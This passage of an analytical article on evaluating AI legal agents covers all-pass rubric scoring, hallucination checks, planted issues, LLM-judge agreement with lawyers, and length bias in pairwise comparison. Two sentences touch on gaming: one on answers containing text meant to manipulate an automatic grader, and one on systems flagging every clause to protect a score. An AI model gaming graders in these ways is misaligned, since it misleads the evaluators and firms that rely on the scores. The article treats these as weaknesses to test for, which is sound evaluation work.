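| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Parthenon | 90.2% | 12.0% |

Judging Parthenon's effect requires both the criterion pass rate and the number of tasks passed. Parthenon raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's criterion pass rate by more than seven points, but the number of tasks passed rose only from 148 to 150, because almost all of the improvement was in memos that still failed. GPT-5.5's criterion pass rate rose slightly more, and the number of tasks it passed nearly tripled, from 47 to 137.

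### Eight risks out of ten

Grupen and colleagues defend the all-pass rule with the example of a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal. They call the report "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after closing. The argument is strong for omissions, because a reader can't tell from the report which two risks are missing. A lawyer who wants to be sure has to go through the contracts again, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

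The all-pass rule is harder to defend for the other criteria. Harvey's rubrics also cover formatting, and a formatting fault fails the task just as a missed consent does. A partner can correct a wrong heading or add up a column of figures in a minute. Grupen and colleagues expect lawyers to delegate work to agents and review it, and a memo with one small gap is then nearly as useful as a perfect one. In its first version of the test, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis also accepted a document only if it had the exact file name the task specified.

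All-pass scoring is even stricter when lawyers disagree about some of the criteria. Suppose three of the 57 Crestview criteria require severity ratings that 70% of competent lawyers would give. If those judgments are independent, a lawyer whose memo is otherwise flawless would pass only 34% of the time (0.7³). *Legal Research Bench* also uses all-pass scoring as its main measure, but its attorneys include a criterion only if they consider it necessary for a correct answer. If they apply that standard strictly, all-pass scoring is justified, because an answer that fails any criterion is incorrect.

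An all-pass rate also distinguishes poorly between weaker systems. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that 13 of the 28 models in its first round passed no task. Partial credit could still have ranked them. It is also unclear how high the rate should be. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives the first published scores, all below 10%, but no figure for human lawyers, so a reader cannot tell whether an experienced associate would pass 90% of the tasks or 30%.

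Artificial Analysis now also publishes a near-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a system missed at most one or two criteria. This helps separate near-misses from poor work, but a missed criterion may still cover the issue that would have stopped the deal. An evaluator could instead ask lawyers to mark the essential criteria before grading, then apply the all-pass rule to those and give partial credit for the rest.

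### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric that lists only what a memo must contain doesn't catch false statements. Suppose an agent finds all nine Crestview issues and invents a tenth, a bank loan that falls due when the company is sold. The memo can still meet all 57 criteria, and the buyer might arrange new financing to repay a loan that doesn't exist.

Checking for hallucinations can change which system scores higher. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes a separate check, built with Harvey, that compares every document an agent produces with the task's source files. A hallucination counts as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a single one reduces the task's score to zero. Across 120 tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, while OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4%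 and averaged 0.03. With the check in place, Muse Spark scored 8.9% and Astra for Law 20.8%.

Artificial Analysis says it added the check because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly affect which outputs lawyers prefer. BigLaw Bench had already deducted points for hallucinations in 2024, but good work elsewhere can make up for a deduction. The new check prevents this by setting the score to zero. That is appropriate when a model invents a loan, but it makes the score depend heavily on whether an error counts as material or minor, and lawyers may disagree about that.

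Comparing an answer with the source files works best for statements about the files, but statements about the law need a different check. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it exists, applies in the right jurisdiction, is current, has the status that the system gives it, and supports the claim. A memo could fail this test by citing a real Delaware case for a point that appears only in the dissent. *Legal Research Bench* fails any answer that cites an invalid web address, which catches some invented sources but not real cases that don't support the claim. CoCoBench goes further, with separate categories for uncited claims, claims based on incorrect reasoning, fabricated authorities, and claims attributed to the wrong source.

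Rubrics can also give too little weight to legal judgment. GPT-5.5 failed 20.2% of all criteria, and Geng and Liu sorted these failures by cause, using a script that read the judge's explanations. Missing facts accounted for 4.7 percentage points, wrong or missing numbers and dates for 3.3, and errors in using legal rules for 2.0. The shares are rough because the script left another 5.0 points unclassified, but they suggest that a LAB score depends heavily on whether an agent carries details from the files into the memo. That is part of an associate's job, but the score is less useful to a firm that wants to know how well a system weighs a doubtful argument.

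### Planted issues

Planting issues gives the evaluator a complete list of what there is to find. In a real acquisition, nobody can be sure that the buyer's lawyers found every dangerous clause, because some omissions come to light only years later, if at all. Crestview has nine planted issues, so a judge can check whether a memo reports each one.

Rubric grading works well for issues with a clear answer. Karkehabadi and colleagues give the example of a document that describes seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, while the supporting schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. Every competent reviewer would report the mismatch, and a system that misses it has made a mistake.

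Planting a contested issue removes the dispute that makes the real task hard. For example, a ban on transfer "by operation of law" may or may not cover a merger. An author who wants to use it to plant a consent issue has to decide that it does, or write a clearer clause. If the author keeps the unclear clause, the rubric may penalise a defensible reading. A clearer clause makes scoring fair, but the agent no longer has to recognise doubt, estimate how a court might rule, or advise a client who must act before the answer is known. A high score on planted issues is therefore good evidence that a system finds and reports clear problems, but much weaker evidence about how it handles contested ones.

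The list also covers only the problems the authors had in mind. A system gets no credit for finding a real problem that they created by accident. And unless a criterion penalises false alarms, a system can protect its score by flagging every clause that looks remotely suspicious. That strategy does little harm in a folder with eight important contracts and nine issues. In a deal with 600 contracts and only a few real problems, the lawyers would spend days on the false alarms.

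In a newer part of LAB, agents search the records of a synthetic law firm. *Recursa* (2026), which uses it to test agents that improve with experience, describes a firm with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files. An agent has to find evidence scattered across these files and decide whether it is complete, current and relevant. The extra files make the search harder and more like real legal work, but scoring still depends on criteria written for each task.

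Benchmark authors could preserve some of the disagreement among experts by including deliberately ambiguous clauses and giving credit to any memo that sets out both readings and advises the client on the risk. Before releasing a task, they could also ask two or three lawyers who haven't seen the rubric to do it. They could then add any issues the rubric missed, and if the lawyers disagree with a severity rating, mark that criterion as contested and leave it out of the all-pass rule.

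## How well automatic graders match human experts

Most rubric benchmarks use an LLM judge to score answers, so their scores are only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. Researchers usually check the judge by having lawyers grade some of the same answers and measuring how closely it agrees with them. Agreement is often fairly high, but many published comparisons use a different measure for the judge than for the lawyers.

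### Five studies

Three of the studies belong to benchmarks described earlier: *Legal Research Bench*, *PLawBench* and *LexRubric*. The other two used students' exam scripts. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models grade 87 German scripts. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four final exams at US law schools. Nagl reports the agreement figures for PLawBench, LexRubric and the US exams. The table gives the best result for the German exams.

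| Study | Judge compared with | Judge's agreement | Experts' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Legal Research Bench* | Majority of three attorneys, 341 criteria | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 | Kappa 0.64, one attorney with another |
| *PLawBench* | At least three experts, sampled items | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86 | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88, one expert with the experts' average |
| *LexRubric* | Experts, 50 tasks | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |
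| Al Zubaer and colleagues, public law | One instructor, 16 scripts | Weighted kappa 0.91 | Weighted kappa 0.91, instructor with assistants |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, criminal law | Research assistants, 71 scripts | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Not reported |
| Cope and colleagues | The course's professor, 205 scripts | Correlation 0.78 to 0.93 | One regraded question |

Legal Research Bench has 413 questions on US law. Before any system was scored, three attorneys and three candidate AI judges marked the same criteria, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly higher agreement with the attorneys, as measured by kappa. Gemini wrongly failed more than three times as many criteria as it wrongly passed, and under all-pass scoring, one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole answer. GPT-5.4's errors were more evenly split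 between wrong fails and wrong passes.

The judge, GPT-5.4, still made frequent mistakes. It failed about 10% of the criteria that most of the attorneys passed, and passed about 17% of those that most of them failed. With nine criteria per question, wrongly failing 10% of criteria would cause more than 60% of perfect answers to fail if the mistakes were independent. In practice, the judge and the attorneys' majority agreed on the overall result for 39 of the 45 answers, so the mistakes seem to have been concentrated in a few answers or to have fallen on answers that failed anyway.

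The builders also checked whether the candidate judges favoured models from their own provider. Each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers by those models, which the builders take as a sign that no judge was lenient towards them. But a judge that graded those answers too generously would also disagree with the attorneys. Knowing whether the judge graded them higher or lower than the attorneys did would settle the question, but an agreement figure doesn't include that information.

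In LexRubric, a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges each criterion separately, and a program adds up the points. The judge's agreement with the experts, a kappa of 0.59, is hard to interpret without a figure for the experts' agreement with one another. The judge did better at ranking models, putting about 90% of pairs in the same order as the experts did (a Kendall's tau of 0.80). Random mistakes on single criteria largely cancel out over hundreds of them. The ranking may also have been easier to reproduce than most, because LexRubric's builders revised or dropped tasks on which a large Qwen model failed to outscore smaller ones.

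The 0.91 for German public law equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the same grading scheme. It is the highest result from 108 combinations of model and prompt, all tried on the same 16 answers to one case, so some of it is probably luck. GPT-5 also came first in criminal law, which suggests luck isn't the whole explanation.

Even so, a third of GPT-5's grades in public law and 58% in criminal law were off by at least two points on the 18-point scale. Weighted kappa can be high despite such errors when the scripts vary widely in quality, as these did, with scores from 1 to 15. The size of the error matters more than the kappa for a student near the pass mark.

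The results from the US exams were similar. On the one question that a professor graded twice, the professor's two sets of grades were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Where the professor and the model differed most, a review found that both had made mistakes. These studies therefore count some of the experts' mistakes as the model's.

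### Majority against individual

In the table, the figure for Legal Research Bench's automatic judges is their agreement with a majority vote, while the attorneys' figure is the agreement between two individuals. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes and eccentric opinions, so almost any competent grader will agree with it more often than with a single colleague. The judges' higher figure therefore doesn't show that they agree with attorneys better than attorneys agree with one another.

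The published percentages allow a rough correction. Two attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria on average. Three people answering yes or no either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. An average of 83.4% therefore means that the attorneys split on about a quarter of the criteria. (That is a lot for a benchmark whose authors kept only questions they thought attorneys would agree on.) The other comparisons follow from this:

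| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with the majority | 87.4% |
| One attorney with the majority | about 92% |
| One attorney with another | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with one attorney | between 79% and 87.5% |

The second row is too kind to the attorneys, because each of them helps to form the majority. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, and it has no clear winner. GPT-5.4's agreement with a single attorney would be at the top of its range if it had departed from the majority only where the attorneys themselves were split, and at the bottom if it had done so only where they were unanimous. It would equal an attorney if about half of its departures fell on split criteria. The builders have the data to work this out. (Their text at one point describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, which would put the judge ahead, but their table describes it as agreement between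 pairs.)

PLawBench's comparison of its automatic judge with human experts may favour the experts. Each expert's grades correlate at 0.84 to 0.88 with the experts' average, which may include that expert's own grades. If it does, and there were three experts, two experts' grades would correlate at only about 0.56 to 0.66, and one expert's grades would correlate at about 0.66 to 0.75 with the average of three other people. The judge's grades are not part of the average, so its correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 would then look better than the experts', although the table suggests the opposite.

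### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a comparison that holds the judge and the experts to the same standard. It asks whether an evaluator could replace one member of a panel with the judge and lose little. With three experts, it works as follows:

1. Set one expert aside and use the other two as the reference.
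2. For each answer, measure how close the absent expert's grade is to the other two grades, and how close the judge's grade is to the same two.
3. The judge wins the answer if it is at least as close as the absent expert. The expert wins if the expert is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts as a win for both.
4. Calculate the share of answers that each of them wins, and subtract an allowance from the expert's share because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts.
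5. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the expert's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat the procedure with each of the other experts set aside, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three.

As an example, the table uses the published scores for the 15 essays in the Thai bar-exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues. It compares Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the study's LLM judges, with each examiner in turn, using squared distances, before any allowance.

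| Examiner set aside | Essays won by Claude | Essays won by the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

Claude is ahead each time, though 15 essays are too few for it to pass the statistical test. One of its wins shows a weakness of the method, which can reward a grade that no examiner would have given. Examiners A, B and C gave the first contested essay 1, 7 and 8 points, and Claude gave it 5.5. Whichever examiner is set aside, Claude's grade is closer to the remaining two grades than that examiner's is, so Claude wins all three comparisons. Yet 5.5 means "acceptable" reasoning under the grading regulation, while examiner A considered the reasoning unusable and the other two considered it good.

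Fan, Ni and colleagues (2026) used the test in *LEXam*, a benchmark built from 340 law exams. Its judge compares each AI answer with a reference answer by the professor who set the question. Nagl reports that this judge passed against three experts. The experts agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of only 0.49. This made the test easier, because the judge only had to match two experts about as closely as the third did. The result supports using the judge in place of one of these experts, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge's grades are right.

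### Siding with the majority

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 26 LLM judges on the Thai essays. On 12 of the 15 essays, the judges' average scores were in line with the examiners'. The other three essays, which omitted the decisive section of the code, were contested: examiner A had given them 1 or 2 points, while examiners B and C had given them 6 to 8. Twenty-two of the judges averaged at least 5 points on these three essays, and 16 of those averaged strictly within the range of B and C. Three more judges averaged lower, but still above examiner A's scores.

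Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to examiner A on the contested essays. It gave two of them 1 and 0.5 points, for the same reason as A, but gave the third 5.5. Its scores on the other essays hardly matched A's. No judge consistently applied the strict reading, although the regulation permits it.

Choosing a judge by its agreement with a panel makes this problem worse. A judge that reproduced examiner A's 15 scores exactly would have an average correlation of 0.68 with the three examiners, and one that reproduced examiner B's would have 0.79. An evaluator would therefore reject the first judge, even though examiner A's minority view is defensible.

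The evidence that LLM judges generally favor the majority opinion is thin, though, because it rests on three answers to one question. The majority was also the lenient side, so the same pattern would have appeared if LLM judges tend to reward a correct conclusion even when its support is incomplete. GPT-5.4 Mini seems to have graded this way, giving the contested essays 7.5 or 8 points while noting that their reasoning was wrong or incomplete. A study would need essays on which most examiners are strict to separate the two explanations.

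Agreement among judges can't make up for this. Three leading models in the Thai study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 with one another, while the examiners had 0.36, so the models' agreement alone doesn't show that the grading is settled. Combining several judges can reduce random errors, but it can't recover a reading that all of them miss. In the German criminal-law scripts, taking the lowest of three small models' grades raised weighted kappa from 0.34 for the best of the three to 0.49.

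An automatic grader that works from a reference answer may also undervalue answers that reach a result by different reasoning. BenGER, the benchmark of German law, uses such a grader. Nagl reports that its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders, and that it disagreed with them most about presentation and about results reached by reasoning that differed from the reference solution. In contested legal work, the second kind of disagreement is more worrying.

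### High marks for failed judgments

The largest gap between an automatic grader and human experts is in the Polish study mentioned earlier, where the grader gave 85 to 90 points to three judgments that an official committee had failed with scores of 8 to 37. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models sit the exam for membership of the chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. In the practical part, each model wrote a judgment on facts it had not seen, under the same time limit as the human candidates. The committee then graded the three judgments by its usual standards.

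GPT-4o graded the same judgments on eight criteria taken from the committee's documents. Sixty of the 100 points were for using the applicable law and connecting the facts to the conclusion. The other 40 were for the structure of the judgment, the wording of its ruling, and language and style. Nagl reports that GPT-4o also had the correct legal analysis when it graded.

An answer with full marks on everything else still needs at least 45 of the 60 points for law and facts to total 85. Style alone therefore cannot explain the score, and the judge must have given credit for legal analysis that the committee considered fundamentally wrong.

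The experiment involved only three judgments, one exam and an older automatic grader, so it doesn't establish how often current graders make such mistakes. The criteria were also general, such as whether the judgment relies on laws that exist and apply. A rubric written for this case could have included a check for whether the judgment applied a particular provision, which is harder to get wrong. But the grader's error was at least 48 points on every judgment, and it failed to recognise answers that should not have passed. A benchmark that reports only average agreement over hundreds of answers could hide a few errors like these.

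### Length and new versions

LLM judges tend to favour long answers, as do human graders of law exams. Among the 13 models in *Legal Research Bench*, those with longer answers tended to have higher pass rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most, averaging about 2,320 words, compared with 536 in the attorneys' reference answers. GPT-5.5 came second overall with only about 990 words. The correlation could come from bias in the judge, or stronger models may write more. Longer answers can also earn points fairly, because each additional paragraph may meet another criterion.

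Before an automatic grader is used, Nagl recommends padding an answer with irrelevant text and grading it again. The score should not rise, and if it does, that suggests the grader rewards length itself. He also recommends removing a decisive reason from an answer to check that the score falls. Answers can also contain text meant to manipulate an automatic grader, so the grader needs to be tested against that too.

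A new version of the judge can change every score, even if the answers and the rubric stay the same. Nagl cites an audit of essay grading, outside law, in which model updates moved a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. On the German exam scale that would be about 2.4 points. The German exam study allows a comparison of three successive OpenAI models with identical prompts. When they had both the sample solution and the grading scheme, their weighted kappas with the human graders were:

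| Judge | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

A benchmark that had switched its judge model automatically from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have lost most of its agreement with the human graders. Evaluators should therefore keep using the same version of the judge model. If they have to change it, they should compare the new version's grades with lawyers' grades and regrade the earlier answers.

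### How much a task-specific rubric helps

Nagl concludes from 19 evaluations of automatic graders in law that the most effective way to bring their grades close to human ones is to give them a rubric written for the task. The direct evidence comes mainly from the two exam studies. In the US finals, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and the professor's was 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Asking for a separate score on each element of the rubric did not improve the result further.

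Al Zubaer and colleagues gave the German models different amounts of information. GPT-5's weighted kappa was:

| Information given to GPT-5 | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Case and answer only | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| With a sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| With a grading scheme | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| With both | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Unlike the other rows, the first row also used a prompt without the instructions for graders. Comparing the second and fourth rows is the fairest test of the grading scheme, because only the scheme differs between them. In that comparison, the scheme improved agreement for 22 of the 27 models in public law and for 18 in criminal law.

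GPT-5.1 was an exception in both subjects. Adding the scheme to the sample solution lowered its weighted kappa from 0.47 to 0.36 in public law and from 0.15 to 0.09 in criminal law. In public law, its kappa was highest with no guidance, at 0.60. Al Zubaer and colleagues offer no explanation. These results don't refute the general pattern, but they mean that evaluators can't assume a good rubric will help a particular judge and have to test the combination they intend to use.

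When a professor and the judge use the same rubric, the judge has information about how that professor distributes points. Closer agreement then shows that the judge can follow the professor's standard, which another professor might reject. This concern applies less to the criminal-law scripts. A legal expert wrote their grading scheme after the research assistants had finished grading, and GPT-5's agreement still rose from 0.39 to 0.60. But the grades and the scheme were not independent, because the assistants had used the course instructor's sample solution and the expert worked from the same instructor's guidance. Each subject also had only one case.

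The evidence supports a slightly broader claim than Nagl's: a judge needs information about what a good answer to the particular task contains, and a reference answer can supply some of it. In BenGER, the judge had only a reference solution and ten general criteria, and still agreed fairly closely with the human graders. Research that Nagl cites found that judges without any such guidance agree with experts only on questions they could have answered correctly themselves. An earlier study of the same German criminal-law scripts gave older models neither a solution nor a grading scheme, and found almost no agreement with human graders.

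### Choosing without a key

Some professional judgments have neither a reference answer nor a rubric, such as a partner's choice between two negotiation strategies or a research manager's choice between two projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choices like the research manager's, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

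With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's 60% runs from about 50%, which is chance, to about 70%, which is still below the human estimate. The result is therefore good evidence that the model did worse than people at this task, but only weak evidence that it did better than guessing. The 60% is also the best score among several models, so it is probably a little too high.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A score somewhat below 50% could still be chance, because guessing on 92 pairs would produce anything from about 40% to 60%. But the rerun showed no sign that models get better at picking the stronger proposal as they become more capable in general. Nobody has shown that this result carries over from research proposals to legal memos. It is still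 a reason to distrust an automatic grader's unaided preference between two pieces of deal work until lawyers have checked its preferences on work of the same kind.

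## Rubrics against pairwise comparison: the direct experiment

Evaluators use both rubrics and pairwise comparisons on legal work but rarely test which method measures quality better. Yang and colleagues tested this in JudgmentBench by having the same group of lawyers use both methods on the same tasks. Pairwise comparison did far better, but a follow-up suggests that much of its advantage may come from answer length.

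### Three versions of each answer

To test rubrics against pairwise comparisons, a researcher needs a standard of quality that comes from neither, because either method would automatically win if its own results set the standard.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried to build the quality differences into the answers. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, answer each task at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, nuance, and judgment (willingness to take positions). A method succeeds if it ranks excellent above good and good above intermediate.

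Other standards also have problems. In a talk about the study, Russell Yang said that counting how often a judge cites each side's brief would mix up the quality of the brief with the strength of the client's facts. Using drafts by junior and senior lawyers would require grading them first, which is what the study was trying to test.

A lawyer with more than 30 years of transactional practice thought the differences between the levels resembled those in associates' work. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, it chose excellent over good 69 times out of 100 and good over intermediate 67 times. The levels were therefore distinguishable, but not by a wide margin.

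The 30 tasks and their rubrics came from BigLaw Bench, and each rubric had between 2 and 26 criteria. Sixteen tasks were transactional and 14 concerned litigation. Of the 51 lawyers, 11 worked at two large US firms, and Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert-labelled data, recruited the other 40. Their median experience was 10 years.

For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. In each comparison, the lawyer had to choose the better answer, even if the two seemed equally good. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours.

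### From preferences to a ranking

In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to turn such choices into a scale. Suppose someone repeatedly compares two handwriting samples. The impression each sample makes varies around a typical value. A slightly better sample wins slightly more than half the time, and a much better one nearly always wins. The share of wins therefore indicates how much better one sample is than the other.

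Most evaluators now use a closely related formula, the Bradley-Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo published it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each answer has a strength, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two strengths. If the excellent, good and intermediate answers have strengths of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the excellent answer beats the good one 62% of the time and the intermediate one 73% of the time. In practice an evaluator starts from the wins and calculates the strengths that make them most likely.

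The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths. Adding 10 to every strength changes none of them, so Yang and colleagues make the strengths for each task sum to zero. The model can therefore rank three memos but can't determine whether any of them is good enough to send to a client.

The model also places every answer on one scale that all the judges share. Thurstone considered this safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. Lawyers are split in this way when some prefer terse drafts and others prefer thorough ones.

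### Individual judgments and pooled rankings

Yang and colleagues measured success by win rate and rank correlation. The win rate is the share of individual judgments that favour the answer from the higher level, with 0.5 expected by chance. For rubrics, the answer with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win. The rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels and compares it with the intended order. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed.

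| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Both differences in accuracy are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in win rates runs from 0.067 to 0.186.

Lawyers who are right only two times in three can produce a nearly perfect ranking when their comparisons are pooled. There were 90 pairs of levels (three for each task), so each pair received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. With only three levels to put in order, the expected rank correlation on these assumptions is about 0.88, close to the 0.908 that Yang and colleagues found.

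Yang noted in the talk that, with enough lawyers, the correlation would approach 1 even if each comparison were right only 51% of the time. At that accuracy, it would take more than 5,000 lawyers per pair for the majority to be right 93% of the time. The 0.908 is therefore what a panel can achieve, while a partner who asks one colleague which of two memos is better can expect the answer to be right closer to 67% of the time.

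The rubric ranking also pooled about 17 scores for each level, but gained little from it. If the errors had been random, a win rate of 54% should have produced a correlation of roughly 0.35, but the actual correlation was 0.150. With only 30 tasks, the difference could be chance. Or the rubrics may have favoured the wrong answers on some tasks, and adding more lawyers wouldn't correct that. The average correlation for rubrics was 0.43 on the litigation tasks and −0.09 on the transactional ones.

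Most of the rubrics' criteria didn't distinguish excellent answers from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the two criterion by criterion, both received the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer received more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

Whether comparing saves time depends on how many systems an evaluator tests. Three answers require three scores or three comparisons, but ten answers require ten scores or 45 comparisons. At the median times, the ten scores would take 47 minutes and the 45 comparisons 86 minutes. Comparing every pair is quicker only with five systems or fewer, although a Bradley-Terry model can also work from a selection of pairs.

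The lawyers were also comparing the same three answers in different pairs, so they had already seen some of the text. Even so, 1.9 minutes is very little time to compare two legal documents. In half of the pairs, the answers differed in length by about 600 words or more.

### Reversing the lengths

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone could have picked it almost every time by word count alone. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers picked the higher-level answer 67% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the longer one, but the result doesn't show how much length influenced them.

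The November 2026 version of the paper reports a follow-up on this question. Twelve of the lawyers returned to pairs they had already judged. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, the new target was 2,200. The prompt still asked for the lower level of quality.

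| Excellent answer compared with | Comparisons | Excellent preferred originally | Excellent preferred after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, Yang and colleagues assume that reversing the lengths reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else:

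original win rate = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after reversal = 0.5 + Q − L

The original result of 70.3% was 20.3 percentage points above chance. Half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7%, or 13.3 points, was associated with length, which leaves 7.0 points for everything else. Length was associated with about 66% of the original advantage over chance.

In the main experiment, the lawyers' win rate was 0.169 above chance with comparisons and 0.042 above chance with rubrics. If this 66% share is removed from the comparison result, about 0.057 remains, and the lead of pairwise comparison shrinks from 0.127 to about 0.015. The 95% confidence interval for the share that remains runs from 6% to 57%, which would put the win rate with comparisons between 0.01 and 0.10 above chance. Comparisons could therefore be worse than rubrics or more than twice as far above chance as rubrics.

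This calculation is only suggestive, because the symmetry assumption may be wrong. The test understates the lawyers' preference for length if they disliked padding in the rewritten answers, and overstates it if the extra words improved those answers by adding useful analysis. Good legal work may also need more words. For example, a memo on a false statement in a sale contract becomes longer and better if it adds a sound section on claiming for fraud.

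Rubric scores may depend on length too. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the reversal with rubrics, so the 0.042 may include such an effect. The follow-up therefore shows only that the original lead can't be taken as a difference in how well the two methods detect legal quality, not that they are equally good.

In the original data, the size of the difference in length had little effect on how often the lawyers chose the higher level. They chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is.

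Other features of the text can have similar effects. *SurveyLens* (2026), a study of AI-written academic surveys, concludes that section titles and headings partly influenced experts who were supposed to compare content. Salinas and colleagues also tested how far length and style could explain the law professors' preferences.

### How far the lawyers agreed

A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, and two lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time. These figures add little to the win rate, because two lawyers who each independently chose the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²).

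The lawyers were also mostly judging different documents. The model had written 50 answers for each task and level so that the results would not depend on a few unusual drafts, but this meant that different lawyers compared the same two answers only three times. Rubric scoring had 206 overlapping cases, with a reliability of 0.442. With so few overlapping comparisons, the data can't show whether lawyers agree more when they compare answers or when they score them.

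The results by experience raise a more serious question about the intended order. Lawyers with up to seven years of practice chose the higher level about 74% of the time. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years did so only 55.7% of the time, and their rubric scores did no better than chance. Presumably the most senior lawyers are at least as good at recognising legal quality. Seven people are too few to settle this, and their practice areas may have differed from the others'. But they may also have valued something the prompts didn't ask for, such as brevity.

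### Automatic graders

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight LLM judges, and all eight had a higher win rate with comparisons than with rubrics. The table shows five of them.

| Grader | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
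| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order much better than the lawyers did, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work. A preference for longer answers would also raise its win rate, and the follow-up that reversed the lengths didn't test for this in Claude because it used only human judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of the four LLM judges it examined, so evaluators have to test the particular judge they use. This will matter for LegalBench2, since Guha lists building and validating faithful LLM judges among the research problems it raises.

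GPT-5.4's rubric scores ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one on only 37% of tasks, which is worse than chance, largely because of deductions. On average, it gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so their net score was slightly lower (7.3 against 7.5). Without the deductions, its scores ranked the excellent answer higher on 83% of tasks. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores raised this share only from 57% to 63%. The longer answers may really have contained more faults, or GPT-5.4 may have deducted more only because there was more text.

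GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the lawyers' pairwise rankings than the larger GPT-5.4 did, with an average rank correlation of 0.611 against 0.375. The smaller model may agree with the lawyers partly because it responds to the same surface features, such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. These features predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices best, the lawyers' choices less well and GPT-5.4's choices least well. The smaller model's closer agreement may therefore not reflect better legal judgment.

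### Objections and replies

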